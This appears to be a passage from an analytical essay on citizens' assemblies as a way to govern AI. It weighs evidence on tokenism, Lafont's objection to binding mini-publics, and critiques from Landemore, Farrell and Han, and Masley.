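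A city has most power over AI as a buyer. It can refuse a product that fails its tests, and if enough cities refused the same product, the supplier would have a reason to change it for everyone. Local governments also control land and building permits, which gives them some say over data centres. But a company that one county turns away can usually build in another, so a refusal protects the county's own water and power supplies without much effect on the AI models themselves.

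Cities have the least power over the frontier AI risks that worry people most. If Amsterdam banned a model with dangerous hacking ability from its public services, someone abroad could still use that model to attack an Amsterdam hospital. The few regions where developers have their headquarters could do more, because they can regulate how those developers train and release models. Local assemblies could still help build the habits and public demand that national rules need, which is a good reason to hold them, but most decisions about frontier models would stay with those who make them now.

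### What happens to the recommendations?

Critics of assemblies in general also accuse conveners of tokenism, or holding an assembly for show and then ignoring it. DemocracyNext's main answer is that public authorities implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of the cases with clear evidence. The figure comes from *Catching the Deliberative Wave*, the OECD's 2020 report. The report drew on nearly 300 cases but had this evidence for only 55, so the 76 per cent represents 42 assemblies.

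Those 55 are unlikely to be typical, because a council that carries out an assembly's proposals has good reason to publicise it, while one that drops them tends to leave no record. If all the undocumented cases had failed, the true share would be about 15 per cent, and if they had all succeeded, about 95 per cent. The figure is decent evidence that authorities sometimes act on assemblies' proposals, but not that they usually do. It also gives cheap and costly proposals the same weight, and includes measures that an authority may have planned anyway.

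Chwalisz and Ieva Česnulaitytė, who went on to found DemocracyNext, led the OECD's work, so people who believe in assemblies decided what counted as a case and as implementation. The count isn't necessarily wrong, and the institute itself says that implementation is hard to measure because it can take years and authorities do not always report it. But a recount by someone with less at stake would be useful, and DemocracyNext's account of Ireland shows why. It mentions four constitutional referendums that followed assemblies and passed, including those on same-sex marriage and abortion. Irish voters also rejected three proposals that followed similar deliberations: a lower minimum age for presidents in 2015 and two amendments on family and care in March 2024. The government had softened the assembly's proposal on care before putting it to voters.

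France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is the most disputed case. Its 150 members met between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals for cutting emissions fairly. Supporters still hold it up as a model, and *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, praises how it turned a distant target into concrete policies. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. He then rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and the 2021 climate law weakened many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half.

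Estimates of how many of the convention's proposals France implemented vary with whether partial adoption counts. The environmental news site Reporterre counted only proposals adopted intact and put the share at about 10 per cent, while ministers included partial adoption and claimed a far higher share. Members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. A parliament is entitled to amend what 150 people propose, and the convention probably produced a stronger law than France would otherwise have had. The problem was that the promise led members to expect something the president could not or would not deliver.

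The French case casts doubt on one of DemocracyNext's safeguards, the public commitment made in advance. Macron's commitment was about as strong as they get, and he broke it with little obvious consequence. The commitment in DemocracyNext's guide is weaker, since a convener can meet it by responding. An honest promise to explain every refusal may serve members better than a sweeping promise to accept everything, but it still lets the convener refuse.

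Standing assemblies are a better answer to tokenism because they still exist a year later to ask what happened, and a new government cannot so easily dismiss them as its predecessor's project. Paris wrote its permanent assembly into the city council's rules in 2021. In July 2024 the council adopted a bill on homelessness that the assembly had drafted, which Chwalisz describes in the collection by Barry and colleagues as a first for a major political body. In three meetings with politicians and civil servants, members reduced 43 ideas to 20 measures by working out what the city was already doing, what they could combine and what would not work. They approved the text unanimously before the council voted. The organisers had invited opposition parties to every full session.

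Joint drafting reduces the risk of tokenism because officials agree to the proposals before the assembly has finished. The city also promised to review progress in July 2025, which is a harder test than the vote because a council can pass a bill and then neglect it. But joint drafting also makes it easier for the convener to capture the assembly. DemocracyNext's guide keeps the convener at a distance from the assembly's work, while in Paris the convener's own staff helped to write the text and could argue against whatever they found inconvenient. That risk may be acceptable when the officials answer to voters and the subject is homelessness, but if an AI company convened the assembly, its own engineers and lawyers would tell members which of their ideas were feasible.

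## Why do some democratic theorists object?

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks that giving mini-publics binding power makes a country less democratic, whoever convenes them and however fair the lottery or sensible the result. Mini-publics are small deliberating groups chosen by lot, including citizens' assemblies. Lafont doesn't discuss AI, but her argument applies to any plan that would let an assembly on AI bind people outside it.

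### Lafont's argument

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Laws coerce people, so citizens of a democracy must be able to see the laws they obey as their own.
2. They can do so only if citizens justify laws to one another with reasons that the others could accept. It is not enough for a law to be a good one.
3. An assembly's members hear those reasons and often change their minds, while everyone else's opinions stay much as they were.
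4. People outside the assembly therefore have no particular reason to think that its majority decided as they would have done.
5. If the decision binds them anyway, they must defer to it blindly, and they are no longer governing themselves.

Supporters often reply that people can trust an assembly's members because the members are like them. Lafont agrees that they are ordinary people, unlikely to have hidden agendas. But a good sample of the population also includes its disagreements. Someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty cannot also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce. If she hears only that most of an assembly backed a proposal, she doesn't know which side won. She could find out by reading the evidence, but then she would be trusting her own judgement rather than the assembly's.

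Before an assembly's first meeting, its members' opinions match the public's, as in a poll. By the last meeting they know far more, and what they have learned may have led them to a conclusion that most people reject. Lafont calls it usurpation if they then claim to speak as the people. Supporters could drop that claim and say only that informed groups decide better, but then experts might decide better still. And if uninformed opinion deserves so little weight, it is hard to see why the public should vote in elections.

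Lafont also expects a backlash. The political theorist Philip Pettit proposed handing oversight of criminal sentencing to a commission that included ordinary people, so that politicians could not exploit a horrific crime to win support for harsher punishments. Lafont answers that politicians would struggle to bring back the death penalty in Europe because most Europeans have made up their minds against it. If a commission settles such a question alone, politicians can stir up everyone else as easily as before. Similarly, if forty people agreed to ban police face recognition, the ban might not survive the first murder that police could have solved with the software.

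### Is the deference really blind?

Lafont's reply to her critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), defines blind deference narrowly. A person defers blindly if she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make if she had the relevant information. A voter who picks a party because it shares her values does not defer blindly, even if she knows nothing about AI, but a voter who picks by tossing a coin does.

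In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (2020) replies to Lafont, arguing that citizens can reasonably take account of other people's judgement in many ways without either endorsing every law or deferring blindly. One of his examples is a citizen who accepts majority rule because, under certain conditions, she gets her way more often than she would under any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen is not deferring blindly.

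Lafont may be conceding more than she intends. If four-fifths of a truly representative assembly back a rule after hearing the evidence, about four-fifths of the public would probably have done the same. Someone who has no idea what they would have concluded therefore has roughly a four in five chance of agreeing with the result. Those odds clearly favour siding with the majority, though Lafont says such a person has no more reason to side with it than with the minority. DemocracyNext looks for "super majority common ground", which improves the odds, but small assemblies make them uncertain. If 29 people voted in Snohomish County, as seems likely, 24 votes were enough to pass a proposal. By the usual statistical margin, support among the wider public could then be anywhere from about 65 to 92 per cent, before allowing for people who declined or dropped out.

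Good odds don't help someone who already knows she is in the minority, such as an illustrator who objects to AI companies training models on her work when most people enjoy the results. They also don't give anyone outside the assembly a chance to argue. "Blind" is probably too strong a word for deference to a large, well-run assembly, but Lafont's demand that citizens justify laws to one another still applies.

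*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, proposes pairing a lottery-chosen chamber with an elected one so that the public can examine each bill before it becomes law. This answers much of the objection, but it does so by taking the final say away from the assembly.

### Advice or power?

Lafont does not want to abolish mini-publics. She wants them to feed public debate, and describes three ways in which they could:

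- A minority can use an assembly's verdict to challenge majority opinion, by showing that a cross-section of the public came round to its view after hearing the evidence. She calls this use contestatory.
- When an assembly agrees with the public but government policy differs, campaigners can use its verdict to show that the public's view is not just ignorance. This is the vigilant use.
- When the public has no opinion yet, an assembly can work out which decisions matter so much that everyone should be debating them. Lafont's examples of this anticipatory use include gene editing, and much of AI policy would fit just as well.

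Lafont also leaves room for some binding power. An assembly might share power with a body that, like a court, does not depend directly on voters' approval, and this need not make the system less democratic. The exception matters for frontier AI because company managers, whom the public did not choose, make most of the decisions. If a lottery-chosen assembly took seats on OpenAI's board, as Landemore and Tasioulas have proposed, it would take power from those managers, not from voters. Lafont's argument is therefore much stronger against an assembly that overrides a parliament than against one that overrides a company.

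Where elected bodies do have the power to decide, supporters of assemblies face a dilemma. If an assembly only advises, the government can ignore it and critics will call it a token. If it decides, Lafont's objection applies. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, warned her that mini-publics without power would be reduced to "mere talk". Lafont replied that campaigners, who already file lawsuits, lobby politicians and organise strikes, would use the recommendations as one more tool. That works only where a strong enough campaign exists. The French climate convention had plenty of public attention, but the government and parliament still weakened many of its proposals.

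DemocracyNext has taken both sides of this dilemma. In its answers to common questions, it says assemblies are "not a replacement to elected politicians", which largely avoids Lafont's objection. As evidence of public demand, however, it cites polling in which 73 per cent of US respondents wanted assemblies to have decision-making authority on laws. In October 2026 it also asked the EU to give a global assembly on AI legal force. The poll doesn't settle the matter because, as Lafont says of similar research, whether people find an arrangement legitimate is a separate question from whether it is legitimate.

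The best way to address this objection is to let an assembly propose and the public decide, as Ireland has done with its referendums. Everyone can then hear the arguments and vote, although many will vote without having followed the assembly's work. Lafont also likes a scheme by the legal scholar Ronald van Crombrugge, in which citizens put forward a proposal and an assembly decides whether to recommend it to parliament. The assembly has some power, but other citizens set its agenda. The Flemish Parliament voted down a bill for assemblies of this kind. Either scheme could work for national rules on AI, but there is no worldwide electorate to ratify a global assembly's decisions.

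### Landemore's defence of the lottery

Landemore, by contrast, argues that all mass democracy is representative, according to Equality by Lot's *Landemore* (2021), on her book *Open Democracy*. In a country of millions, a few people always act for the rest, and elections are only one way of choosing them. She thinks elections are a poor way because they favour people who stand out and shut ordinary citizens out of power. Her ideal is a large assembly chosen by lot that can take up any subject. Everyone else could put proposals to it by petition, contribute online and vote in referendums on the most important questions.

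Those openings partly answer Lafont's objection, since people outside the assembly would no longer have to accept whatever it decided. The future of elections is less clear. In a symposium on the book, the philosopher Joshua Cohen asked whether Landemore wanted to replace elected bodies or add to them. Jane Mansbridge, the Harvard political theorist who introduced the symposium, reads her as wanting both, depending on the circumstances.

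Daniela Cammack, who studies ancient Greek democracy, raised a harder question in the same symposium. If anyone may attend a meeting, she argued, we can infer that those who stay away are content to let others decide. The same is true of people who could vote but don't. But people whom a lottery doesn't select have made no such choice. Petitions and referendums restore some of that choice, but organising a petition takes time and money, which favours the well-connected people Landemore wanted to stop favouring.

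Landemore has been frank about legitimacy in her plan for AI. She compares the unrepresentative first draft that chatbots might produce to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected instead of throwing away. The comparison is fair, but it also supports her opponents' case, because women won the vote through decades of organised campaigning, and a lottery doesn't create organisations that can campaign.

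### Where does lasting power come from?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object to assemblies in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI and democracy, though they don't write about DemocracyNext. They think that researchers who favour assemblies picture democracy as a discussion among disinterested people. In practice, they argue, it is a contest between organised groups that expect to face each other again. A party that loses an election hands over power because it might win the next one, and groups compromise with rivals whose help they may need later. Parties, movements and associations keep people loyal through those defeats and bargains, which an assembly that meets for three weekends cannot do.

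DemocracyNext says assembly members find common ground because they take part as people who live in a community rather than as representatives of a party, belief or cause. Farrell and Han object that this leaves out the organisations that could make a government act on what the members agree.

Their main example is an algorithm for deciding which patients in the United States receive donated kidneys, which David Robinson described in his book *Voices in the Code*. The weight it gave to age or medical history could determine who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they had to include patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. Reaching agreement took a decade. Not everyone was happy with the result, but most of those involved could accept it.

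The case is good evidence that people with a stake in an algorithm can help govern it, but weaker evidence against assemblies, because nobody tried one on the same problem. The circumstances were also favourable, since patients and their families were easy to identify and everyone wanted a transplant system that worked. Frontier AI affects almost everybody, but most people too slightly for them to join a group about it. The transplant process also took a decade, which is more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

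Farrell and Han's other example, ISAIAH, is a multi-faith coalition in Minnesota that helped win a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-vote majority in the state senate. A year earlier, the US Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion, which angered some of the coalition's member groups and pleased others. The coalition held together, partly because its organisers were used to negotiating with one another. They meet for four hours every other Monday, or about a hundred hours a year, while an assembly member typically serves once, for forty hours. Farrell and Han admit that few groups work this well and that strong associations can also serve authoritarians, as some did in Weimar Germany. They accept citizens' juries as a supplement to ordinary politics, and think longer-lasting assemblies would do better because members would develop shared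 interests.

Alvaro Oleart and Nicolás Palomo Hernández go further and call for mass politics in place of mini-publics. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (*Journal of Deliberative Democracy*, 2025), they argue that mini-publics take the conflict out of politics and involve people only as individuals. They want parties, trade unions and social movements to fight these questions out in public. Software that makes assemblies bigger or cheaper, they say, distracts from both faults and gives technology companies another market.

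They observed an EU citizens' panel on virtual worlds in 2023. The organisers gave members virtual-reality goggles so that they could meet as avatars in a virtual European Commission. The goggles mainly created obstacles for older and less technically confident people, and almost all of that session took place on ordinary video calls instead. The panel's final recommendations were friendly to business and called for close cooperation with the private sector. That may reflect how the Commission ran the panel more than any fault in choosing people by lot, and businesses also lobby political parties.

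### Can deliberation grow?

Oleart and Palomo Hernández cite DemocracyNext's own researchers as people who treat size as the problem to solve. This is only partly fair. In 2025 McKinney and Chwalisz, in *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation with and beyond AI*, wrote that technology alone cannot scale deliberation. They also worried that using AI to add participants would weaken the trust that members build over coffee or on walks between venues. The five kinds of growth they describe affect the theorists' objections differently:

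- More participants, or evidence gathered from the wider public, would give more people a hearing, though most would still take no part in the deliberation.
- Above the national level public debate is thin, so a transnational or global assembly bypasses less of it.
- A larger number of assemblies, in workplaces and cultural institutions as well as governments, would give more people a turn.
- Deeper impact answers the charge of tokenism, but if it comes from binding power, it runs into Lafont's objection.
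- Better deliberation may improve the decisions, but it may also leave the members further from public opinion.

DemocracyNext's other answer to the problem of small numbers is rotation, which would let many people take a turn over time. Chwalisz and colleagues list it with sortition and deliberation among the institute's basic principles. A standing assembly of 100 people that replaced all its members every six months would need 200 people a year. Over sixty years of adult life, about one person in eight would serve in a city of 100,000 adults, but only about one in 4,000 in a country of 50 million. For half of its adults to serve once, that country would need more than 4,000 new assemblies every year, about four times as many as the world has held so far. Rotation is therefore a good argument for local assemblies but a weak one for national or global ones. Even locally, the prospect of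 serving later does not give anyone a reason to endorse a rule that other people have already made.

If most people never serve, they have to decide how far to trust those who do. Vrydagh (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, reports the political theorist Mark Warren's suggestion that people could follow the work of assemblies on subjects they care about and trust the others. Lafont warns that if people trust an assembly enough to vote for whatever it recommends, a proposal that would otherwise have won 65 per cent in a referendum might win 80, and its opponents would face a majority that looked far more convinced than it was.

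Nobody at DemocracyNext seems to have answered Farrell and Han directly. The institute's closest reply is its work on what it calls civic infrastructure, which *Scaling Democratic Innovation* (Chwalisz and McKinney, 2026) defines broadly enough to include networks, physical spaces, laws and education. The paper's leading example is Arantzazulab, a democracy laboratory that opened in Spain's Basque Country in 2020. The region had no assemblies then, and within five years it had several, some of them permanent. Such an organisation can train facilitators and win over officials, and its work lasts longer than any one assembly. But it doesn't answer Farrell and Han's question about power, because it has no mass membership that could strike, or vote a government out, if politicians ignored what an assembly said.

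A smaller project comes closer to answering it. Arantzazulab and DemocracyNext planned experiments with sortition and deliberation in two cooperatives of the Mondragon Corporation, a large Basque group of worker-owned businesses. The members of a cooperative share an interest that continues after an assembly ends. A trade union could use the same method for AI. Members chosen by lot would work out what limits they want on software that monitors them, and the union would then bargain with employers for those limits.

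### Could a majority impose its values?

The blogger Andy Masley is worried instead by the demand that AI as a whole should be "democratic". He does not object to assemblies, and he calls deliberation "a great model for specific decisions the government makes". *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* contrasts pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different values live together, with a homogenising kind, which makes everyone conform to what the majority believes. Masley imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone wants to build, so the Muslims would probably never get a mosque.

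He sees the same impulse in campaigners who say that nobody wants data centres, even though about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. He also points out that chatbots with the average American's values would be unsure about evolution and more conservative than many supporters of democratic AI expect. He would prefer communities with different values to have their own models. But he thinks the public has a right to democratic control over dangers that affect everyone, such as easily available weapons or companies that become too powerful.

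His worry is therefore a weak objection to an assembly on how a county should use AI, and a stronger one to Landemore's plan for a global statement of what AI should and should not do. She suggests reporting the results of the first consultation by region, so that an average doesn't hide disagreements. That would help a region that differs from the rest of the world, but not a minority within a region.

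A high voting threshold does not reliably protect minorities either. In Masley's town, Catholics have just enough votes to meet an 80 per cent threshold for banning the mosque, and if allowing it required 80 per cent, the Muslims would lose even more easily. Deliberation might change some minds, since members would have to listen to their Muslim neighbours, but the minority's surest protection is a right that no assembly can vote away and that a court will enforce. An advisory assembly in a constitutional democracy leaves such rights in place. A global assembly with legal force would need similar limits, and someone would have to decide who sets and enforces them.
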